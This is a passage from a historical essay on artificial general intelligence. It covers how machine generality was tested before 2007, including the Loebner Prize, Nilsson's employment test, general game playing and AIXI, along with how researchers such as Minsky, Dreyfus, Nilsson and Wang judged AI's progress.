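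Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. A graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 could do roughly 80 trillion simple calculations a second, which is 80 million MIPS if each calculation counts as one instruction. He was less successful at predicting which methods would use this power. He thought other kinds of learning program suited robots much better than neural networks did. He also expected machine intelligence to develop from movement and perception upwards, as it had in animals, but broad competence arrived first in programs trained on text.

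### Where today's general systems came from

Today's most general AI systems, large language models, descend mainly from this line of work. Like Bengio's network, they represent words or pieces of words as lists of numbers, use backpropagation, and first learn by predicting what comes next in a text. The main addition is the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017 that lets a network draw on any earlier part of a long text instead of only the last few words. By 2020, a language model could transfer what it had learned to a wider range of tasks than any system could in 2007. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without further training.

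Later systems also built on TD-Gammon's approach. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, using one learning procedure for all three. After training language models on text, developers now also improve them by having them learn from success and failure.

The link from Bengio's network to GPT-3 is strong evidence that work done before 2007 contributed to general intelligence, but nobody had that evidence at the time. It also doesn't make the earlier programs general. Getting from Bengio's network to GPT-3 took another seventeen years of ideas, along with cheap graphics chips and the text of the internet. Critics in 2007 could have known, however, that researchers were already applying a single way of learning to one task after another, with less and less human help.

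### The case for symbolic components

Some researchers think this account gives neural networks too much credit. Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, argued in 2025 that the newest models had vindicated "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines networks with explicit symbols and rules. His main evidence was that the models did much better when they could write and run programs. In 2026 he made a similar case about coding agents, which surround a language model with hand-written code that controls what the model does next.

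The evidence for a symbolic contribution is strongest in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind published in 2017, had a rating of 5,185 when it combined its network with a search through possible moves, a method that comes directly from symbolic AI. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, so it would almost never beat the full program.

Tools helped language models as well. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored 38.6 per cent with tools on a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, and 25.4 per cent, about two-thirds as much, without them. The tools included web search, so running programs can't account for the whole difference.

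Mathematics offers a clearer comparison of learned models with and without symbolic programs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of symbolic programs, including the proof checker Lean. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of six in ordinary language, without a proof checker or other tools. The symbolic programs had been useful, but stronger learned models could do without them.

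Marcus's argument also depends on a broad meaning of "symbolic". A language model that runs a program uses explicit symbols and rules, but it learned how to write the program from examples. Newell, McCarthy and Lenat wanted people to put the knowledge and reasoning into symbols in advance. The success of today's systems supports keeping symbolic tools much more than it supports that older plan.

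## How generality was tested and measured by 2007

GPS, Soar, Cyc and the neural networks could each be called general in some sense, but nobody could say which was the most general, because researchers had never given them all the same test. Counting the tasks each had completed wouldn't have answered the question, since people had prepared most of those tasks for the program in advance. By 2007 researchers had proposed several shared tests, the oldest of which came from the mathematician Alan Turing.

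### The Turing test and the Loebner Prize

In 1950 Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss and proposed a game in its place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average judge at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

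The judge in a Turing test can ask about anything, so a designer can't prepare the program for just one subject. But almost every system of the period would have failed, so the result doesn't show how they differed. SHRDLU could hold a limited conversation about blocks but would have failed at the first question about anything else, and Deep Blue couldn't have replied at all.

From 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner paid for a yearly contest based on Turing's game. He offered $100,000 for a program that passed a full version of the test, and a much smaller prize each year for the most human-like entrant. No program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so at first the organisers let each entrant choose a single topic and told the judges to keep to it. Joseph Weintraub won the first contest with PC Therapist. His topic was "whimsical conversation", which excused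 sudden changes of subject and answers that made no sense.

Five of the ten judges took PC Therapist for a person. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine. One of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare, according to *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which surveys the tests of machine intelligence then available.

Half the judges is well above Turing's 30 per cent, but restricting the contest to one topic changed what it measured. MYCIN's prescriptions had done well in a similar blind trial in 1979. A blind test on one subject can show skill in that subject or, in PC Therapist's case, skill at avoiding it, but it can't show generality.

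The Loebner Prize's organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995, and nobody had won the $100,000 prize by 2007. Richard Wallace's program ALICE, which won the annual prize three times between 2000 and 2004, compared the judge's words with tens of thousands of stored patterns and printed the reply paired with the best match. Legg and Hutter complain that contestants gain by imitating human weaknesses, for example by making typing errors or pretending to be slow at arithmetic.

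Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, tried one of the Loebner entrants. He asked whether its nose was between its mouth and its eyes, and it replied that it couldn't tell him. When he told it his daughter's name and then asked what her name was, it changed the subject. In 2005 he argued that Turing had described a goal rather than a useful test, because failing it, like getting a rejection letter after a job interview, gave no hint of what had gone wrong. Few AI researchers tried to pass the test, so it gave them no path of improvement.

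Cohen thought a good test should be only slightly too hard for existing programs, and should get harder as they improved. His model was robot soccer, whose organisers changed the rules each year to move towards the distant goal of beating the human world champions. He also wanted tests to demand wide coverage from the start, even if the programs did poor work. For example, he would have preferred a program that wrote bad five-page reports on any subject to one that wrote excellent reports on a few.

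### Text compression

In 1999 Matthew Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test's pass or fail with a measure of how far a program could compress ordinary text. The better a program predicts the next character, the fewer bits it needs to record it. Legg and Hutter put the best programs at about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people at about 1. A score of 1.5 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 equally likely characters each time, and a score of 1 bit to choosing between two. This number of equally likely choices is the same idea as a language model's perplexity, with characters in place of words.

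Compression therefore gave a graded score that anyone could reproduce with little effort. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. They also noted that a young child knows a great deal about how to act in the world, but little of it would help to compress an encyclopedia. These were reasonable objections in 2007, when the largest language models only counted word sequences. Prediction later proved a much better route to broad abilities than they expected, but in 2007 a good compression score still wouldn't have shown that a program could do anything except predict text.

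### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, proposed an "employment test" that measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs, taken from an official American list of more than 1,500, includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, tour guide and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied that people do all of them, so a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to as well.

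Others suggested using a single task to test many abilities. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, doubted in 2007 that any robot would ever make coffee in a home it had never seen before. Ben Goertzel later proposed that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree as a human student would. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranks Nilsson's test as more demanding than either. Nilsson's test also makes it easier to give partial credit, since a machine that can do a tenth of all jobs gets a tenth of the marks.

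But the employment test gives partial credit only once a machine can do a whole job. XCON configured computers and MYCIN chose antibiotics, and each of these was only part of somebody's job. If there were 1,500 jobs with 20 tasks each, and engineers automated one task in every job, they would have automated 5 per cent of the tasks and still scored zero. The test would therefore have missed most of the practical progress between 1970 and 2007. It would also have missed most of the progress towards generality, since neither Soar nor any neural network of the time could do a whole job.

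A high score wouldn't necessarily mean that any one machine was general, because engineers could in principle pass by writing 1,500 separate programs, one for each job. Nilsson argued against this method. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his call for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. He wanted to start with a system that had a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

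An example with invented figures shows the appeal of a teachable system. Suppose a special program takes 50 person-years for each job, while a teachable system takes 5,000 person-years to build and one more to learn each job. For ten jobs, the special programs take 500 person-years and the teachable system 5,010. The two approaches take about the same effort at 102 jobs. For all 1,500, the special programs take 75,000 person-years and the teachable system only 6,500. A company that wants to automate one job will therefore sensibly choose the special program, even if a teachable system would take far less work for society as a whole. The calculation also assumes that a teachable system can be built in 5,000 person-years, and in 2005 nobody knew whether it could.

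In 2008, Nilsson still presented the employment test next to Turing's in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Nobody had gone through the list of jobs and published a score. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's aim in 2012, but thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to develop a detailed measure of AGI.

### The Remote Labor Index

The nearest present counterpart to Nilsson's test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects had taken them a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files that came with it, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work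 meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six of the 230 that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

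These scores aren't readings on Nilsson's scale, because the two tests differ in several ways:

| | Employment test | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | whole jobs | single projects |
| Physical work | included | excluded |
| Dealing with customers or colleagues | included | excluded |
| Range | more than 1,500 jobs | 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork |
| What takes the test | any number of machines | one agent for all the projects |
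| Standard | acceptable work | at least as good as a professional's |

Nine of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs are mainly physical, including dishwasher and hand packer, and several others consist largely of talking to people. A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would therefore leave much of his list untested. The index's projects also come with a finished brief, whereas an employee often has to find out what needs doing and keep doing it for years.

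The index is a better test of generality than Nilsson's in one respect. A single agent attempts every kind of project, so engineers can't pass by building a separate program for each. Few freelancers could produce professional work in architecture, animation and data analysis, so one person would probably score far below 100 per cent. A high score is therefore good evidence of breadth, though it doesn't show whether the agent can be taught a job in the way Nilsson wanted.

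### General game playing

In 2005 the AAAI began a competition that tested one kind of generality directly. Its organisers, at Stanford, gave programs the rules of a game only just before the match. A program then had a fixed time to study the rules and a shorter time for each move. The games ranged from simple puzzles to variants of chess, and the organisers often altered familiar ones, for example by joining two sides of a checkers board to form a cylinder. The winner received $10,000.

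The rules were written in a logical language that described the starting position, the legal moves, their effects and the conditions for winning. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reports that tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines, while chess or checkers may take several hundred. The language had no built-in notion of a board or a piece. In competition the organisers also disguised the names in the rules, so a program couldn't recognise "king" and use stored advice about kings.

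In this competition, a program had to work out which features of a position mattered without human help, and the first three winners did so in different ways. Deep Blue couldn't have entered, since it played only chess, and GPS would have needed a person to define the important differences for each new game.

The 2005 winner was Cluneplayer, by James Clune of the University of California, Los Angeles. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes how a later version of the program judged positions. It first collected expressions from the rules that might be worth counting, such as the number of red pieces. It then played random moves and kept the quantities that changed gradually, since those that change sharply between moves are a poor guide to who is winning. It used these to estimate the likely payoff, how many more moves one side had than the other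 (which Clune called control), and how likely the game was to end.

For checkers on a cylinder, where the final score depends on the difference in pieces, ten minutes of analysis gave the following formulas for red:

- payoff = 50 + 10 × (red's lead in all pieces)
- control = 0.087 × (red's lead in kings) + 0.042 × (red's lead in ordinary pieces)
- chance of ending = 0.083 − 0.002 × (steps left before the limit of 50)

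Suppose the program, which had received no advice about checkers, is evaluating a position in which red is two ordinary pieces ahead, neither side has a king, and 20 steps remain. On a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is an even game, the payoff is 70. Control is 0.084, which converts to 54.2 on that scale. The chance that the game ends now is 0.043. If the game continues, the program gives payoff a weight of 0.341 and control a weight of 0.659, for a combined value of about 59.6. The position is therefore worth 0.043 × 70 + 0.957 × 59.6, or about 60.

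This kind of analysis could also go badly wrong. The final game of the 2006 competition was a variant of checkers in which captures were compulsory. Cluneplayer, which came second that year, gave too much weight to restricting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces.

Fluxplayer, from Dresden University of Technology, won in 2006. Schiffel and Thielscher (2007) explain in *Fluxplayer* that the program measured how close a position came to meeting the rules' definition of a win. In ordinary logic, a position that meets two of three winning conditions is simply not a win. Fluxplayer used fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, to value that position above one that meets only one condition. It also favoured positions close to the end of the game if it was winning and avoided them if it wasn't. This method worked best in games where the winning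 condition could be met bit by bit.

CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and again in 2008 without any formula for judging positions. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, describe how it played out a large number of imaginary games from the current position and chose the move with the best average result. To decide which move to try next in these simulations, it added a bonus to each move's average:

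average result + C × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of simulations from this position, n is the number that began with this move, and C controls how much the program explores. Suppose C is 40 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A averages 60 over 90 simulations, and move B averages 50 over the other 10. The formula gives A about 69 and B about 77, so the program tries B next. B has the lower average, but ten simulations are too few to be sure it is worse. If B continues to do badly, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to A.

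Researchers had recently used the same kind of simulation to make great progress in Go, where scoring formulas had failed. The method's success in unfamiliar games is a clear case of transfer, and almost every later entrant adopted some version of it. Genesereth and Björnsson have no doubt that the programs of 2012 could easily beat the early ones.

In 2007 the organisers planned about 80 matches for each program, followed by an exhibition match between the winner and a person, according to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007). A person won the first exhibition match, and programs won all the later ones up to 2012. These few matches are weak evidence of how programs compare with people in general, but the competition itself produced many results, with more than 400 matches in 2006 alone.

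The competition left out much of what makes new problems hard. Programs received complete and correct rules, could see the whole position and didn't have to cope with chance. They also had little use for experience from earlier games. By 2013 the methods had found few uses outside game playing. The organisers several times considered renaming the contest "General Problem Solving", which would have reflected its roots in work like the General Problem Solver (GPS). Like GPS, the programs needed somebody to state the problem formally, but after that they needed much less help than GPS did.

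### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", wanted a measure that would cover every possible task. He and Marcus Hutter started from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game, a maze or a laboratory, and it also sends a reward that shows how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

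Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros, for example, has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so 20 extra bits reduce it to about a millionth.

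Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which have the most weight.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI, and programs can at best approximate it.

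A toy version with only three environments shows how the formula behaves. Suppose their complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32:

| Agent | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 0.5 in every environment | 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031) | about 0.20 |
| Perfect in the simplest, useless elsewhere | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Perfect in the most complex, useless elsewhere | 1 × 0.031 | about 0.03 |
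| Perfect everywhere | 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031 | about 0.41 |

Deep Blue is like the agent that is perfect only in the most complex environment. Chess takes a long description, so even perfect play adds almost nothing to the total score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that Deep Blue was narrow.

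However, the agent that can handle only the simplest environment beats the all-rounder, which would have to score more than about 0.62 in every environment to overtake it. A specialist can therefore do well if its speciality is simple enough, so universal intelligence doesn't measure breadth alone. The full sum has infinitely many environments, which makes extreme cases like this less likely, but the simplest environments still count for most. Medicine and housekeeping would count for very little. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

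An environment's complexity also depends on the language used to describe it. Legg and Hutter measure complexity with a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But if that limit is 10 bits, a weight can change by a factor of about 1,000. Suppose that on another machine the three toy environments have complexities of 5, 3 and 2 bits instead of 2, 3 and 5. The all-rounder still scores 0.20, but the other two agents swap scores, so the agent that came last now comes first.

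Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could alter the ranking, but expected the effect to be small for simple machines and highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a suitably chosen machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any program's score close to the maximum. Their proof relies on machines picked to produce this result. Even so, the ranking means little until people agree on a natural reference machine, and nobody has found a convincing way to choose one.

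A related measure did produce a usable test. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity. It uses a measure of complexity that, unlike K, can be computed, because it also takes running time into account. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. Hernández-Orallo tried the test on people, and the results looked sensible.

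As a test of machines, the C-Test has the same weakness as an ordinary IQ test. Almost everyone who is good at letter series is also good at other kinds of reasoning, but a programmer can write a program that does letter series and nothing else. GPS solved a letter series in the 1960s after Ernst supplied relations such as "next letter".

### Readings and definitions

By 2007 some of these measures had given results, while others existed only on paper:

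| Measure | Results by 2007 | Could a narrow program do well? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test on one topic | PC Therapist fooled five of ten judges in 1991 | yes |
| Turing test on any topic | no program had passed | probably not |
| Text compression | about 1.5 bits per character, against 1 for people | yes |
| Employment test | none | no, but a large collection of narrow programs could |
| General game playing | winners in 2005, 2006 and 2007 | only if it could play many games |
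| C-Test | scores for people | yes |
| Universal intelligence | none, apart from comparisons of very simple agents | yes, in a simple enough environment |

Of these tests, only general game playing both produced regular results for machines and made specialised preparation nearly useless. But its results began in 2005, covered only games, and ranked the entrants against each other rather than on a fixed scale, so nobody could use them to compare the programs of 2007 with those of 1970. In 2007, both the people who said machines had come little closer to general intelligence and those who disagreed were therefore relying on their judgement of particular systems.

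## What researchers concluded about progress, 1995 to 2007

Without a common test, researchers judged AI's progress from the systems they knew. Many of the field's best-known figures published their judgments between 1995 and 2007. They agreed that nobody had yet built a machine with general intelligence, but disagreed about why, and about whether decades of specialised work had brought one any closer.

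### Minsky and Lenat: hardly anyone had tried

Marvin Minsky, one of the proposers of the Dartmouth meeting, was the harshest critic inside the field. In an interview for David Stork's book *Hal's Legacy*, which Pennachin and Goertzel quote in the preface to their own book, he said that no one had tried to make a thinking machine and that AI had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". In 2003 he told a Boston University audience that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", according to Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). He particularly disliked the fashion for small robots, because graduate students were spending three years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart.

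Minsky (1996) argued in *Smart Machines* that no chess program could recognise printed text, no text recogniser could prove a theorem, and no theorem prover could play competent chess. He added that some people had suggested joining such programs together, but nobody had a good idea of how to do it.

He blamed this partly on how programmers worked. In the 1960s he and Seymour Papert had tried to build a robot that could see and handle objects. One researcher wrote a program that looked for an object's edges, but it failed when the edges were hidden or faint. Another tried to find surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only sometimes. Minsky concluded that a machine needs several methods and a way to switch when one fails, much as people can recognise a friend by voice or walk if they can't see the face. But programmers had learned to pick one good method and remove its bugs,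 so he criticised how people had tried as well as how few had.

Minsky, a harsh critic within the field, thought AI had made good progress for about a decade after the setbacks of the late 1960s. In *Smart Machines* he wrote that theoretical progress began to slow around the end of the 1970s, while applications were spreading. At a 2011 symposium he again said there had been a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s before "something went wrong" (*unthinking machines*, MIT Technology Review, 2011).

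Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, gave a longer list of causes in a talk at Stanford in March 2006, "Whatever Happened to AI?" His ten factors fall roughly into three groups: researchers' incentives, the way sponsors funded the work, and machines' lack of common knowledge. The first two support Minsky's view. A young researcher who needs results within a few years will sensibly choose a small problem, and Roger Schank made a similar complaint in 1984. The lack of common knowledge would have troubled even a well-funded team with the right goal. For example, a machine must know that ice cream melts to infer from "Ann left the ice cream in her bag all afternoon" that the bag was ruined.

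Minsky exaggerated when he said no one had tried. Soar, Cyc and Brooks's robot Cog were all serious attempts. Neither incentives nor funding can explain why Cyc fell short, since Lenat had staff and money for decades.

Later events also weaken the argument that progress had to wait for people aiming at general intelligence. Today's broadest systems use methods that came largely from research on speech, translation and handwriting. But OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the laboratories that built broad systems from those methods, had general intelligence as their stated aim from the start. Minsky was probably right that the goal needed more people working on it directly, but much of what those people used came from the narrow work he dismissed.

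A single language model can now read printed text, prove theorems and play at least passable chess, which answers Minsky's 1996 complaint. This is mainly because developers trained one large network on a huge range of text, rather than combining many separate methods as he had recommended.

### Dreyfus and Winograd: the method was wrong

Hubert Dreyfus thought that plenty of people had tried, and that their failure was evidence against their method. He had criticised symbolic AI since 1965, and his main objection concerned how a program could tell which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age and past results, which a program could easily store. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Such facts are endless, and on most days nearly all of them are irrelevant. A program could never finish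 checking them all, and if it had rules about which facts to check, it would need further rules about when those rules apply, and so on without end.

In a 2007 paper, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, Dreyfus discussed programs designed to avoid this problem. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger held that people mostly deal with familiar situations directly, without reasoning from a list of facts. Brooks's robots and Pengi, a program that played a video game, worked somewhat like this, reacting to their surroundings without a central store of facts. Dreyfus thought this was an improvement, but the programs couldn't learn that something new mattered, because their designers had fixed in advance what they would respond to. He found a more promising model in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied how learning changes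 the activity of an animal's whole smell system. Even so, Dreyfus thought a machine would come to share people's sense of what matters only if its designers also modelled a body like ours, with human needs, pleasures and pains, and he doubted that anyone could do this.

One reply was that a program could learn from examples what is relevant. Dreyfus had considered this in 1992. He accepted that neural networks could work without rules, but argued that they would generalise as people do only if they shared the human sense of which things are alike. He thought this sense depended on having a human body and way of life.

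Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written facts and rules has held up very well, but his claim about bodies has not. Language models have no human body or needs, yet they can pick out what matters in questions about medicine, law or horse racing. They seem to have absorbed much of the human sense of similarity from text written by people with bodies. A defender could say that the models borrow this sense from people, but Dreyfus expected that machines couldn't get it at all without something like a human life.

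Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU, also gave up on the symbolic approach. He called it a "dead end" in an interview for Swaine's *AI* (2007), an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal. Nils Nilsson was much more hopeful about AI as a whole, but he wrote in *Controversies and Alternative Paradigms* (2013) that symbolic AI had seemed to be losing momentum in the 1980s.

Winograd thought machine learning was the most productive part of AI. But he expected it to lead to many "somewhat intelligent" systems that would never converge on human-like intelligence. He said researchers would need a deep understanding of real nervous systems to achieve that. Machine learning has since produced much broader systems than he expected, with little help from neuroscience.

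Rodney Brooks made a better forecast in the same article. He thought the data on the web and the power of ordinary computers had brought AI to a "new threshold", though he added that it would be very hard to make such systems as flexible as a two-year-old child. Data and computing power turned out to be two of the main things neural networks had lacked.

### Menzies, Hearst and Hirsh: specialisation as maturity

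Other researchers thought the field was doing well. Tim Menzies, introducing a 2003 magazine issue on AI's achievements, cited how ordinary the technology had become as evidence. One of his undergraduates had casually mentioned running some data through four learning programs. The student was not an expert, but he had installed and started Weka, a free collection of such programs, in less than three minutes. Menzies also described a small university team that had built a system for finding contradictions between English sentences, mostly from existing parts. He wrote that such software would have been science fiction in the 1980s.

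Weka is better evidence of generality than most of Menzies's examples. The same programs could look for patterns in hospital records, sales figures or soil samples without anyone writing new rules for each. But a person still had to collect the data, choose the question and decide whether the answer made sense. Menzies also repeated DARPA's claim that AI planning software had saved more money in the 1991 Gulf War than the agency had ever invested in AI research. If true, this would justify the spending, but it has little bearing on general intelligence.

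*AI's greatest trends and controversies* (Davis, Boden and colleagues, 2000) is a collection of short statements that Marti Hearst and Haym Hirsh gathered from 23 prominent people, including Dreyfus, Feigenbaum, Simon and Brooks. Its abstract describes some contributors as optimistic and others as pessimistic, so it is weak evidence that the field as a whole was content with specialisation. Researchers nevertheless often name Hearst and Hirsh as defenders of specialisation. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites the collection when attributing to them the view that turning to smaller, more manageable problems was a sign of maturity.

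Within ten years of Menzies's article, neural networks had begun to replace the leading methods in speech and vision, and language followed soon afterwards. A mature field usually keeps its basic methods for longer than that, so there is good reason to doubt that AI had matured by 2003, although many of its tools had.

Menzies was less satisfied than this position suggests. He thought people wouldn't remember anything in AI 200 years later unless the field achieved much more. General human-level intelligence was still the long-term goal, and he dreamed of a word processor that would write articles like his while he went to the beach. Language models can now write such an article, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 is a good candidate for something people will remember.

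Menzies also disagreed with Nilsson about whether AI would survive as a single field, expecting the shared goal of general intelligence to hold it together. Nilsson had warned of "fission" in a 1999 lecture. As AI became more useful, he said, its parts might join neighbouring subjects such as statistics, linguistics and control engineering until no central field remained. Lighthill had predicted a similar split in 1972. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, thought that successive fashions had already left the field with "mutual ignorance between factions".

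AI did remain a single field, but mainly because of a shared method, which nobody in this debate seems to have expected. By the early 2020s, researchers in vision, speech and language were all using similar neural networks, so an improvement in one area could quickly help the others.

### Nilsson: a detour that would help

Nilsson feared that the field would split, and he wanted it to return to its original goal. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described a shift from general programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one small area. He thought AI was starting to shift back towards programs with broad, human-like competence, which would use performance programs as tools, much as people do.

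Nilsson's forecast was the most accurate of the period about how a general system would work. Language models now call on search engines, calculators and proof checkers. But he expected the change much too early, since general models that used tools became common only in the 2020s, more than 25 years after he announced the transition. He also couldn't have known from the specialised programs where the general part would come from. MYCIN and Deep Blue could be tools, but neither offered a way to build a program that could use them.

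*Routes to the Summit*, a 2006 talk by Nilsson, compared AI's history to climbing a mountain. The early climbers set up camps for neural networks, logic and other approaches, and the first slopes were easy. After the combinatorial explosion and other difficulties stopped them, they improved their equipment with methods such as Bayesian networks, Walksat, reinforcement learning and support vector machines. Many of these methods were so useful that climbers left the mountain for "green valleys", where they solved problems in biology, business and defence. By 2006 the remaining climbers were turning their attention back to the summit, which Nilsson thought might take another fifty years or longer to reach.

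The comparison helps reconcile Minsky's and Menzies's accounts, since people left the original goal but made progress on methods while they were away from it. But it depends on people being able to tell the valleys from the routes up. Machine translation would have looked like a valley in 2006, yet the language models that Google and others built for it turned out to be close to the most successful route.

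Nilsson was right that faster, cheaper computers would let more people try more ideas. His guess that general intelligence would take fifty years or more will prove wrong if anyone achieves it before 2056. Whether the guess already looks too cautious depends on the definition. Machines have come most of the way in twenty years if general intelligence means writing, programming and reasoning across many subjects, but they are further from doing nearly every human job, including the physical ones on his employment test.

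### Wang, Goertzel and Pennachin: a separate field

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, agreed that AI's subfields had made remarkable progress. But he thought this progress would never add up to a thinking machine, because most specialised programs mix general principles with tricks that work for only one problem. He argued that the two are very hard to separate afterwards.

Wang therefore distinguished what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and thought only the second showed intelligence. He wanted researchers to measure how widely and how quickly a system's abilities change with experience. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, and he excluded from AI any problem for which a program already has a method that finds the best answer and enough time to run it.

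Wang wanted to start with a small general core that could learn, and attach specialised programs to it later. He compared the core to a pair of hands. A purpose-built tool will nearly always do a particular job better, but no collection of tools can replace the hands that use them. He thought the system should begin as a general-purpose child and become an expert in whatever it had experience of, rather than be a new General Problem Solver. His own attempt, a reasoning system called NARS, had the same built-in rules for every subject and acquired its knowledge from experience.

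Wang and Minsky both thought mainstream AI had neglected the main problem, but they wanted opposite designs. Minsky thought the brain was a "kludge", an untidy collection of hundreds of mechanisms that evolution had added to fix one another's faults. He accused psychologists of "physics envy" for looking for a few simple principles. Wang, by contrast, thought intelligence was a single mechanism at its core.

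Several meetings brought together researchers who wanted to return to the goal of general intelligence. In 2004 AAAI held a symposium on reaching human-level intelligence by integrating systems, and in 2005 the main neural-network conference included a workshop on human-level AI. Wang's 2006 paper came from another AAAI symposium, on how cognitive science could help with AI's hardest problems. Wang writes that such topics became "less taboo" in these years, though they were still far from popular. The first AGI workshop met in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. Because the mainstream still mostly rejected the approach, its supporters started their own annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

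The preface to Pennachin and Goertzel's collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) says that AGI research aimed to engineer general intelligence "in the short term". In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Ten years later nobody had built a machine with general intelligence. The condition in his title makes the forecast hard to test and hard to count as a clear failure. Neither Novamente nor NARS, the movement's own designs, led to the general systems of the 2020s.

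The AGI movement probably influenced later AI mainly through its people and their ambition. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. DeepMind mostly used neural networks and reinforcement learning, which researchers outside the AGI community had developed.

Goertzel also misjudged where the important work was happening. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), written after he visited the company and talked to its research director, Peter Norvig, he explained why he doubted a rumour that Google was secretly developing a general intelligence. He was probably right about the company's intentions, but its work was closer to what later succeeded than the work of most projects that aimed at general intelligence. Google published its language models trained on two trillion words that same year, and its researchers invented the transformer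 ten years later.

### McDermott and Goertzel on Kurzweil's forecast

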